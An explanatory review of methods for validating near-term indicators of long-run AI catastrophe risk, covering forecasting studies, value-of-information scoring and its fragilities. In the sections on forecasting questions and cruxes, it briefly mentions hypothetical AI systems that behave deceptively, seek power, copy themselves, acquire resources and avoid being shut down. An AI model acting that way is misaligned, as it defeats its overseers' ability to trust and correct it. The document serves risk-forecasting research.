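# Validating short-horizon indicators as proxies for long-horizon AI risk

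## What it would take for a near-term indicator to track a long-term risk

A short-horizon indicator of AI risk is a quantity or event, observable within a few years, that people use to inform a question about the much longer run. Examples include AI systems' test scores, counts of harmful incidents and forecasters' track records. Validating an indicator means finding out how much information, if any, it carries about the long-run outcome. Economists and epidemiologists validate their indicators by comparing past readings with outcomes that are now known, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe because none has happened.

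*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, calls the long-run question one cares about the "ultimate question." In the study, this is whether the global human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Members of the public can forecast it on the forecasting website Metaculus, in a 2024 question series also called *Conditional Trees*, where the end date is 1 July 2100.

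The question of whether fewer than 5,000 people will remain by 2100 offers no past cases to learn from. If the answer is no, we won't know until 2100, long after the decisions it should have informed. If it is yes, any survivors are unlikely to be scoring forecasts. The scoring would therefore be biased in favor of forecasters who gave low probabilities, because their forecasts would probably be scored only if they turned out well.

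Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a practical trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are of debatable relevance to the long run, while clearly relevant ones may take decades to resolve. They recommend a portfolio of both kinds. That is sensible, but the quick questions belong in it only if they are related to the slow ones.

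### The indicators in use

Capability benchmarks are standard tests for AI systems. MMLU, for example, tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND.

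Incident counts record harms that AI systems have caused. Some forecasting questions turn such a count into a yes-or-no event by setting a threshold for a single very large incident. One question by McCaslin and colleagues resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several listed things, such as preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

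The short-run accuracy of forecasters is a more indirect indicator, based on the idea that people who have been right about AI over one year deserve more weight when they make forecasts over seventy years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a typical result. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults, the best score at the start was 72 percent. The median forecast for the end of the period was 88 percent, and the actual score was 81 percent. The forecasters correctly expected improvement but predicted nearly twice the gain that occurred.

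### Three meanings of "tracks"

The claim that a near-term indicator "tracks" the risk of catastrophe can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence. A household barometer can illustrate the differences, with a sharp fall in the reading as the indicator and a storm within the next day as the outcome.

The weakest sense in which an indicator can track a risk is correlation. A barometer tracks storms in this sense if storms follow sharp falls more often than they follow steady readings. Showing this requires a long record of days, with storms noted after both kinds of reading, but no theory of the weather. The question clusters of Karger and colleagues are correlational in this sense. In one example, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs of a world in which AI has displaced large numbers of white-collar workers by about 2040. They were to pick signs that correlated strongly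 with that outcome and weakly with each other. But nobody had a record from which to measure either correlation, and the simplest clusters rest, in the paper's words, on "informed observers' hunches".

In a second sense, which concerns belief, the barometer tracks the storm if learning the reading should change a reasonable person's probability that a storm is coming. This often goes along with correlation, but not always. Someone who has just seen the approaching front on radar learns almost nothing more from the barometer, however good its record. A person who understands air pressure has reason to worry when the reading falls, even if they have never kept a weather record. The test compares the probability of a storm given a falling reading with the probability given a steady one, both conditional on everything the person already knows. These probabilities can come from a model or from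 expert judgement. Since judgement may be wrong, it needs checks on whether the probabilities are coherent, whether people later revise their views in the way they said they would, and whether similar judgements have held up on questions that did resolve.

*Conditional Trees* uses "informative" in this second sense. Its experts gave the catastrophe an average probability of 17 percent. They also estimated the factor by which a given event would raise or lower that probability, and the study multiplied 17 percent by the average factor. It also uses judgements of this kind to calculate value of information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the ultimate question from learning an indicator's answer.

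The third meaning is causal, which means that changing the indicator would change the outcome. The barometer doesn't meet this standard, because moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Establishing a causal link requires either intervening on the indicator and observing what follows, ideally with random assignment, or understanding the mechanism very well. Someone who only wants a warning doesn't need this evidence. It is essential when someone acts on the indicator itself, as when a company trains its models to do better on a safety test and then infers that the danger has gone down. Medical researchers have long used short-term measures in this way, and call them surrogates.

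### The basic quantities

Suppose someone has kept the barometer record for 1,000 days, with these invented results:

| | Storm within a day | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No sharp fall | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Write U for the outcome and c for the indicator event. P(U) is the overall probability of a storm, here 5 percent, and P(U|c) is its probability given a sharp fall. The usual measures are then:

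- Sensitivity, P(c|U), the share of storms that a sharp fall preceded: 40/50, or 80 percent.
- False-alarm rate, P(c|not U), the share of storm-free days on which the reading fell anyway: 95/950, or 10 percent.
- Positive predictive value, P(U|c), the share of alarms that a storm followed: 40/135, or about 30 percent.
- Relative risk, P(U|c)/P(U): 0.296/0.05, or about 5.9.
- Likelihood ratio, P(c|U)/P(c|not U): 0.80/0.10, or 8.

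Epidemiologists usually calculate relative risk by dividing P(U|c) by P(U|not c), the risk when the indicator event is absent, which gives about 26 for this table. Dividing by P(U) instead is convenient in forecasting because a person can multiply their existing probability of U by the result when c occurs.

The likelihood ratio does the same job for odds: the odds after the alarm equal the odds before it times the ratio. Storms start at 1 to 19, a sharp fall makes that 8 to 19, and 8/27 is the 30 percent in the list. The two measures are linked by the formula

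relative risk = LR / (1 + P(U) × (LR − 1)),

where LR is the likelihood ratio. When the outcome is very rare the two are almost equal. Relative risk also has a ceiling of 1/P(U), because no probability can exceed one. A person who starts at 17 percent can multiply by 5.9 at most, while one who starts at 0.1 percent has room for a factor of 1,000. This makes it awkward to compare how strongly a worried expert and a sceptic respond to the same event.

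Rarity lowers positive predictive value the most. If the same barometer, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, is moved to a place where storms come on one day in 1,000, the odds of a storm after a sharp fall in pressure are 8 to 999. More than 99 alarms in 100 are then false.

Nobody can fill in the table for an AI catastrophe. Researchers can record whether an indicator event happened, which gives the row, but the column stays unknown until 2100, and sensitivity is undefined if there are no catastrophes to divide by. Researchers have two options. They can replace the counts with judgements and test those judgements as well as possible, or they can fill in the table for a different outcome, one that resolves sooner or has happened often, and argue that the result carries over to AI catastrophe.

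### Where the question came from

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) presents a research agenda developed with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the replies and then answer again. Of 32 experts invited, 15 took part, and 12 of them scored a list of research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, whether from historical data or near-term progress, as the most important question, at 4.62. Its feasibility score of 3.84 was also above the average of 3.35. They rated how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be as the least feasible question, at 2.13, and gave it 4.10 for importance.

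This group was fairly hopeful about checking forecasts and quite pessimistic about learning how far ahead forecasting works. Only eight or nine people scored each of these questions, which is weak evidence for any ranking. The agenda also does not resolve the most important question here, which is whether near-term progress can validate a long-term forecast before that forecast resolves.

The agenda has one clear success. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. But in that case the outcome was only a higher point on the same scale as the indicator, whereas no single scale includes both benchmark scores and the death of nearly everyone.

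Most long-run questions look more like the ones Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) studied in *Future Indices*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They began with three scenarios for 2025 that differed in how tense US-China relations were and how well the AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into "predictors", such as rising tension, and chose measurable quantities for each, including trade, visas, public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Then they asked a crowd of forecasters, mainly graduate students, to forecast those quantities.

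"Trend departure" is the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection of the historical trend, divided by the projection's confidence interval so that steady and erratic series can be compared on the same scale. The crowd's forecast for trade in 2021 was $142 billion below the projection, which had a confidence interval of $156 billion, so the departure was 0.9. The simple average across the four measures of tension was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth raised the average to 0.8.

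The team acknowledged the gap between what they could measure and what they wanted to measure, but they bridged it by judgement, deciding which quantities stood for which predictor and which predictors pointed to which scenario. By far the largest departure in their results, 5.2 for remote software jobs, favoured a scenario they judged less likely than the other two. They also chose not to combine the predictors into a score for each scenario because they thought this would magnify errors in selection and weighting. CSET's follow-up, *Crowd Performance Analysis*, compared the crowd's forecasts with the results on the 16 such questions that had resolved, and found early signs that the crowd could spot departures from trend. Those 16 results are evidence about the forecasters' ability, but not about whether trade and visas were good indicators of the scenarios.

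*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) tries to link near-term indicators to long-term risks by mapping causal relationships. Experts list milestones on the way to a major event, draw arrows wherever progress on one would allow progress on another, and then look for "canaries", which are milestones that unlock many others or lie on the only path to an important one. In one illustration, the event is large-scale voter manipulation. Campaign managers might report that people stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and a key one, perhaps the ability to detect sentiment in text, would become the indicator to monitor.

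The name "canary" is slightly misleading. A canary in a mine is like the barometer, since reviving the bird does not clear the gas. A milestone in one of the graphs in *Artificial Canaries* is supposed to be a cause of what comes after it, which is a stronger claim and harder to support. The arrows in the graphs record what experts believe about technologies that do not yet exist. *Artificial Canaries* warns against underestimating how difficult such links are to estimate and suggests that later research might test them.

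### The state of validation in 2026

Six years after the research agenda, the RAND review finds that little of that testing has been done. It covers the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines primarily as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Sarma and colleagues write that the field has no resolved forecasts to learn from, since AGI is a one-time event that had not occurred, and that the relevant events are too rare for regular feedback. Older predictions are not much help either, because most were informal and had vague targets. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 of them and found the experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

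According to the review, forecasters' short-run accuracy may also be a poor indicator. Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. A person may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90 percent on MMLU by a given date and still be badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence in general. The review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the field relative to skilled generalists' knowledge of forecasting. Most of the models that shape expectations come from single teams or individuals, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

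The review still ranks the available signals. It rates trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates as highly robust, and specific predicted dates as low. According to a note under the ratings, they measure how consistent and independent each signal is, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines". A high rating therefore doesn't mean that a signal has been validated as an indicator, because agreement among signals is not evidence that they predict the outcome. Even a signal that did predict the date of AGI would not show how likely AGI is to end in catastrophe.

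## Choosing indicators and scoring them by expected change of belief

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have to start from events that people would regard as warnings of one. McCaslin and colleagues asked people which events would change their minds about the risk, rewrote those events as forecasting questions, and had forecasters estimate how much they would learn from each answer. The resulting scores put very different indicators on one scale, so readers can compare a wave of frozen bank accounts with a computer passing the Turing test. But the scores measure only what people believe, and people can be mistaken about what an event would show.

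### From interviews to a ranking

The team first chose its ultimate question, whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, and then interviewed 21 experts in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accuracy on short-run questions. The team found the experts through its funder and its own contacts, so they were not a representative sample of their field. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10 percent.

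Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question, then brainstormed events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, described it in more detail, and estimated the risk again assuming it had happened. The interviewer repeated the exercise for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070, so that the answers formed a chain of increasingly strong warnings. McCaslin and colleagues call a diagram of such a chain, with a probability on each branch, a conditional tree. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions. Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones, and the team thinks its technique may have encouraged this.

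Question writers at the institute turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. For each question they rated, forecasters supplied two numbers: P(c), the probability that the event happens, and P(U|c), the probability of the ultimate outcome if it does. They did not have to estimate the risk if the event doesn't happen, because it follows from the other numbers:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c)).

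This scoring works only if a forecaster's probabilities are coherent. The probability that the warning event and the catastrophe both happen, P(c) × P(U|c), can't exceed the probability of the catastrophe, P(U). Suppose someone puts the catastrophe at 1 percent, gives a warning event a 30 percent chance, and says the event would raise the risk to 5 percent. The chance of both is then 1.5 percent, which is higher than the 1 percent they gave the catastrophe. Forecasters often made this mistake at first. The survey software prompted them to revise, and the team contacted anyone whose answers still failed the check.

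The same rule limits how much a likely event can raise anyone's estimate of the risk. Relative risk can never exceed 1/P(c), so an event with a 50 percent chance of happening can at most double the estimate.

The last step was to rank the questions. Careful judgements took about 20 minutes each, too long for all 75, so eight superforecasters first gave snap judgements of about a minute per question. The team used these, along with five colleagues' guesses about what experts worried about AI risk would say, to choose most of the questions for the main survey. To check the screening, the team also included two randomly chosen low-scoring questions. The same eight superforecasters then rated the shortlist at length, and 11 experts each rated three or six randomly selected questions.

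### Making an idea resolvable

A forecasting question needs a date, a threshold and a rule for deciding the answer. Ideas from interviews rarely have all three, and adding them usually changes the idea. The question writers drafted several versions of each question and compared how much of the original idea each captured, how easily someone could settle the answer, and how it might resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reasons.

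One interviewee worried about a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of an important part of administrative life, for instance by blacklisting them, and the authorities respond with half-measures. The finished question replaced this with a list of thresholds. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country keep at least 1 percent of the population from their money for a year, restrict the movement of more than 3 percent for three months, or meet any of several similar conditions. Anyone with the figures could settle the question, but it omits the half-hearted response and probably counts some events the interviewee did not have in mind. A note in the question mentions that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over suspected financial crime, a number larger than 1 percent of the British population. An automated fraud filter that kept enough accounts frozen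 for long enough could therefore make the question resolve yes while doing roughly what banks already do.

Another common solution is to ask a panel. One interviewee's idea was that someone could physically make an extinction-level virus and that small groups would have the technology to do it. The finished question resolves yes only if, in 2030, 60 percent of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists agree that such a pathogen is or will probably be possible within 70 years, and 30 percent agree that it could probably be made for under $5 million. Another question depends on whether a single researcher, Joe Carlsmith, says he is at least 90 percent confident that a type of AI he has defined exists. These questions are easy to settle, but the forecaster has to predict both the technology and what certain people will think of it.

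Tight definitions can also exclude an event that most people would say had happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. In its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). On 12 June, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

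Question writers may also change an expert's idea deliberately, because a question that will almost certainly resolve one way provides little information. McCaslin and colleagues sometimes dropped conditions or moved thresholds to make the answer less predictable. This can raise a question's score while moving it further from what the expert was worried about.

### The formula

Write p for P(U), q for P(c), p1 for P(U|c) and p0 for P(U|not c). The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-no question is its entropy, in bits:

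H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely, as with a fair coin, and falls to zero as either becomes certain. The value of information (VOI) of an indicator is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the indicator resolves:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p1) − (1 − q)H(p0).

An event therefore scores well if it has a fair chance of happening and would change the forecaster's probability a lot. No indicator can remove more uncertainty than H(p), the amount removed by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. McCaslin and colleagues report most of their results as a percentage of this maximum, VOI divided by H(p), because raw VOI depends heavily on the forecaster's initial probability. Someone who puts the risk at 17 percent has 0.66 bits of uncertainty, while someone who puts it at 0.25 percent has only 0.025 bits, so even the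 best possible indicator would have a low raw VOI for the second person.

### A worked example from 2026

In LEAP's ninth wave, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They did so under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress.

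Treat rapid progress as the indicator event, and assume that it has a 25 percent chance and that slow progress is the only alternative. In 1,000 imagined futures, the numbers are:

| | Catastrophe by 2100 | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Slow progress | 15 | 735 | 750 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The overall risk p is 4 percent, and the entropies are H(0.04) = 0.242, H(0.10) = 0.469 and H(0.02) = 0.141 bits. Then

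VOI = 0.242 − 0.25 × 0.469 − 0.75 × 0.141 = 0.019 bits.

Dividing by 0.242 gives about 8 percent, so learning in 2030 which scenario had occurred would leave about 92 percent of the uncertainty.

The expected change is small partly because the forecaster starts from the overall risk of 4 percent, which rapid progress multiplies by only 2.5. The risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, but that ratio compares the two scenarios with each other, not with the forecaster's starting point. The indicator also doesn't cleanly separate the futures in the table that contain a catastrophe from those that don't. Of the 250 futures with rapid progress, 225 contain no catastrophe, and 15 of the 40 catastrophes happen in futures with slow progress.

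News of rapid progress would make the forecaster less certain, since 10 percent is closer to even odds than 4 percent is. The VOI is positive only because slow progress, the more common answer, would reduce uncertainty enough to outweigh this. McCaslin and colleagues define VOI in a way that hides this effect. They use Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new set of probabilities has moved from the old one, and average it over the two answers. This average always equals the VOI given by the entropy formula. In a footnote, they also mistakenly equate the two measures for a "yes" answer alone. Here the divergence for rapid progress is 0.048 bits, while the entropy rises by 0.227 bits.

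A bigger ratio doesn't help much. For catastrophe by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08 percent under slow progress and 1 percent under rapid progress, a ratio of more than twelve. On the same assumptions, the indicator removes about 10 percent of the uncertainty. To do much better, an event has to occur before most catastrophes and be absent from most futures without one. For example, an event with a 5 percent chance would remove nearly half of the uncertainty if its occurrence raised the risk from 4 percent to 60 percent and its absence lowered it to about 1 percent.

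The example ignores the survey's moderate scenario and assumes that rapid progress has a 25 percent chance, which is close to a figure from LEAP's first survey. In that survey, experts predicted what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the results as the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent. A predicted share is not the same as a probability, and someone who is 51 percent sure that everyone will pick "rapid" has no obvious share to write down. After readers objected, the institute reworded the result as a predicted share of votes. The example's answer isn't very sensitive to the 25 percent assumption. The indicator removes between 5 and 6 percent of the uncertainty if rapid progress has a 10 percent chance, and about 7 percent if it has a 50 percent chance.

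Using the two medians is a more serious simplification because they may come from different people, so the 8 percent may not match any expert's beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this by calculating each person's score separately and then averaging the scores.

LEAP's ninth wave also shows why an event that people already expect is limited as an indicator. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For anyone who holds that view, seeing such an event can raise their estimate of the risk of a larger catastrophe by a factor of at most 1.6. They might learn more if no such event happened by then.

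### What the study found

To test whether the interviews were worthwhile, McCaslin and colleagues compared the resulting questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The superforecasters rated both sets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

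It is unsurprising that the interview questions did better, since people are drawn to website questions because they care about the answers, whatever these imply about extinction. The comparison also favoured the interviews somewhat, because the team had screened its own questions for high scores and had chosen the others for popularity. The interview questions were nine times as informative but still not very informative, with the near-term ones averaging 1.2 percent of the maximum score. Readers also can't add up the scores of several questions, because different indicators may provide the same information.

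The scores did differ by type of question. These are some of them, with the percentage of the maximum shown as "score":

| Event | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: score | Experts: relative risk | Experts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or similar, by 2030 | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Developers or experts conclude, after a costly incident, that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively, by 2030 | 3.2 | 0.98% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
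| AI passes the Turing test set in a well-known bet, before 2030 | 1.1 | 0.27% | 0.8 | 0.15% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| No AI exists that is both general and demonstrably aligned, by 2070 | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

Both groups expected to learn far more from the warning shots than from the Turing test, which has attracted much more public attention. Superforecasters put the chance of reaching this milestone at 43 percent and experts put it at 57 percent, so the result was uncertain, but neither group thought it would change their estimates of extinction risk much. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments which mostly track AI capabilities and investment may be giving them too much weight.

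The two groups would change their minds in opposite directions on the question about aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its developers intend. The experts thought that if no such system existed in 2070, alignment had failed. The superforecasters seem to have reasoned that a world without one would probably have no very capable AI, and so would be safer. An indicator can therefore be informative to two people who would draw opposite conclusions from it.

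The experts also expected to learn much more from the later questions. Their average score was 5.9 percent for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, compared with 0.63 percent for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). This is discouraging for anyone who wants a warning soon. These experts were the people most worried about AI, and the questions were partly based on the worries of people like them, yet they thought a typical answer in 2030 would remove less than 1 percent of their uncertainty.

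### How fragile the scores are

The superforecasters' average relative risk of 13.4 for the first warning shot in the table comes almost entirely from one person. This forecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent and of the warning shot at 0.5 percent, and would have raised the extinction estimate to 10 percent if the warning shot happened, a hundredfold increase. Half of the extinction risk this person saw therefore came from the 0.5 percent chance that the warning shot happens, and the formula gives the question 25 percent of the maximum score. The other seven superforecasters thought the warning shot was more likely but would hardly have changed their extinction forecasts if it happened. Their average relative risk was about 1, and their average score works out to about half a percent of the maximum.

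So we can't conclude that superforecasters would react seven times as strongly as experts, whose relative risk was 1.9. The experts' estimates started at about 17 percent on average, so they had far less room to multiply. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping the outlier, arguing that one unusual person in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is possible, but this person didn't hold the view very firmly, since their answers in the quick screening round had given the same question a score of just 1.8 percent.

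Other forecasters changed their minds too. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's one-minute scores and their 20-minute scores was 0.03, close to zero. In the screening round, a question about whether deep learning revenue would double every two years scored zero on every superforecaster's answers. In the main survey, it ranked second among the 2030 questions. The two months between the rounds and the team's rewording of a few questions may explain some of the changes, but not this many.

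The correlation for the 2050–2070 questions was 0.99, mainly because a single forecaster gave one question, about AI accidentally killing more than a million people, a very high score both times. Most of the other questions from that period had correlations between 0.1 and 0.4.

The screening round did no better at predicting the experts' scores. Five colleagues stood in for the experts, and their near-term rankings ran opposite to the scores the experts later gave. One of the two questions the team picked at random from the bottom half, about AI making purchases on its own, ranked second among the experts' near-term questions. The team kept only 13 of its 75 questions for full ratings, so it may well have discarded better indicators than the ones it kept.

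The ranking within the shortlist is also uncertain. Four to six experts rated each question, and after correction for multiple comparisons, no question's average score differed significantly from any other's in either group. The study gives reasonable evidence that asking experts for warning signs produces better questions than choosing them by website popularity, but much weaker evidence about which warning signs are best.

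### Looking for indicators that would settle an argument

A question can also be useful because two people expect to agree more once they know the answer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such questions in a project reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and later in the journal *Risk Analysis* (December 2025). They recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

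The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. In this study, a crux was an indicator question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the ultimate question. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour on each of four more. The ultimate question was broader than in the conditional trees study, covering both extinction and a collapse in population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

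Rosenberg and colleagues scored the cruxes by VOI and by "value of discrimination", the amount by which the answer is expected to shrink the gap between two people's estimates. One of the highest-scoring cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that such a demonstration would worry them. The worried participants would relax somewhat if several more years of progress passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, however, the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

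Both sides did find some questions individually informative. At least half the people in each group had one worth 5 to 10 percent of the maximum. In the report's example of such a question, a worried participant starts at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a reassuring event that would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent. Without that event, their estimate would rise to 29.7 percent. Most people would call a drop from 25 to 6 percent a major change of mind, but by the entropy formula the question removes only about 5 percent of the uncertainty.

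No indicator that resolves by 2030 settled more of the argument, largely because the two groups disagreed mainly about what happens later. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate of the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 and 30 percent. If the sceptics expect the danger to arrive centuries from now, an uneventful 2030 is consistent with their view and is only slight evidence against the view of someone who expects trouble in the 2040s.

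The participants' views changed during the project for reasons that had little to do with the cruxes. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent in two months, more than the best crux was expected to move it by 2030. Of the six people who lowered their forecasts, three said governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. The sceptics' median barely moved, from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

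These results don't independently confirm those of the conditional trees study. The eight superforecasters who rated the conditional trees questions had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so both sets of results depend heavily on the same few people's opinions.

### Scores of belief

VOI measures what a person expects to learn, given what they already believe. An astrologer who expected the position of Mars to reveal a great deal about next year's wars could get a high VOI and still pass the coherence check, which detects contradictory probabilities but not false beliefs about how the world works.

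One of the most informative cruxes in the adversarial collaboration was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take this as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable, but only if some of those peers have examined the evidence themselves instead of following each other.

There is little research on how well people make forecasts of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover questions that resolve within two years, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to elicit conditional forecasts. They suggest returning to the participants once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether people change their estimates as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt that they will. Between July 2023 and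 the spring of 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. The cause may have been news about AI, or simply thinking through combinations of events. If thinking harder can quadruple an estimate, a predicted change of 10 or 20 percent in response to an indicator is hard to trust. Even if people do update exactly as they predicted, this shows only that they can predict their own beliefs.

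### How wording changes the answers

The definition of the catastrophe matters because people often use "AI risk" for different events, and an indicator's score for one need not hold for another. In an earlier forecasting tournament, whose results Rosenberg and colleagues summarise, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

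Looser terms make forecasts harder to compare. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. LEAP's median expert gave a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if AI progress is rapid. The panels contain different people, but a gap this large suggests that the first panel took "catastrophic" to mean something much milder.

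Changing only the verb in a question can change the probability someone gives. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that a person has only partly seen. They know that one side has a star and that three others might. Asked how confident they are that a star *will* come up, they could reasonably say 1/6, because they are sure of only one star. Asked whether a star *could* come up, they may reasonably say 4/6. A forecaster who knows very little about how AI might cause a catastrophe is in a similar position, so two experts with identical beliefs could give very different numbers if they understood the question differently.

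The format of the answer can have an even larger effect. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. When respondents had to give odds of one in some number, and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. One of the institute's researchers regards this mainly as a problem of measuring very small probabilities, and it may well affect practised forecasters less. But it matters for VOI because the starting estimate limits how far a person can move. Expressing VOI as a percentage of the maximum adjusts for the starting point only if the format distorts the conditional estimates in the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

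Careful testing of survey questions helps reduce misunderstandings. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023, describes testing the questions on people who explained their interpretations as they answered. Even so, respondents gave quite different answers about when AI could do every task better and more cheaply than humans and when it could automate every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The difference surprised the survey's designers.

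## Testing those scores, and the forecasters, against events

A value-of-information score is a person's prediction of how far an answer will move their own beliefs. Researchers can check similar predictions on questions that resolve within weeks. They can also check the forecasters, by comparing their records on recent questions with their views about 2100. These tests are separate because an accurate forecaster may be bad at choosing indicators, and an indicator may be informative to everyone without showing which forecasters to trust.

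### Scoring indicators by how a market moves

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick out events that later change people's minds. Its ultimate questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on world events. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at 24 cents, the price implies a probability of about 24 percent. The team started with 108,101 markets and kept 293 after removing those on sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with any that were short-lived, thinly traded or nearly certain.

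For each market, Dai and colleagues picked a 30-day window and gave eight models the same news articles, all published before the window began. Each model proposed one yes-no question that should resolve within the window and bear on the market's question. Another model, with access to later news, worked out the answer and when it became known. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after, and scored the change in bits using Kullback-Leibler divergence. A proposal too vague to resolve scored zero.

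Each question resolves only one way, so we can't observe how the price would have moved under the other answer. A single question's score is therefore not its VOI. But over many questions, the average divergence should approach the average VOI, provided that prices behave like a coherent forecaster's beliefs.

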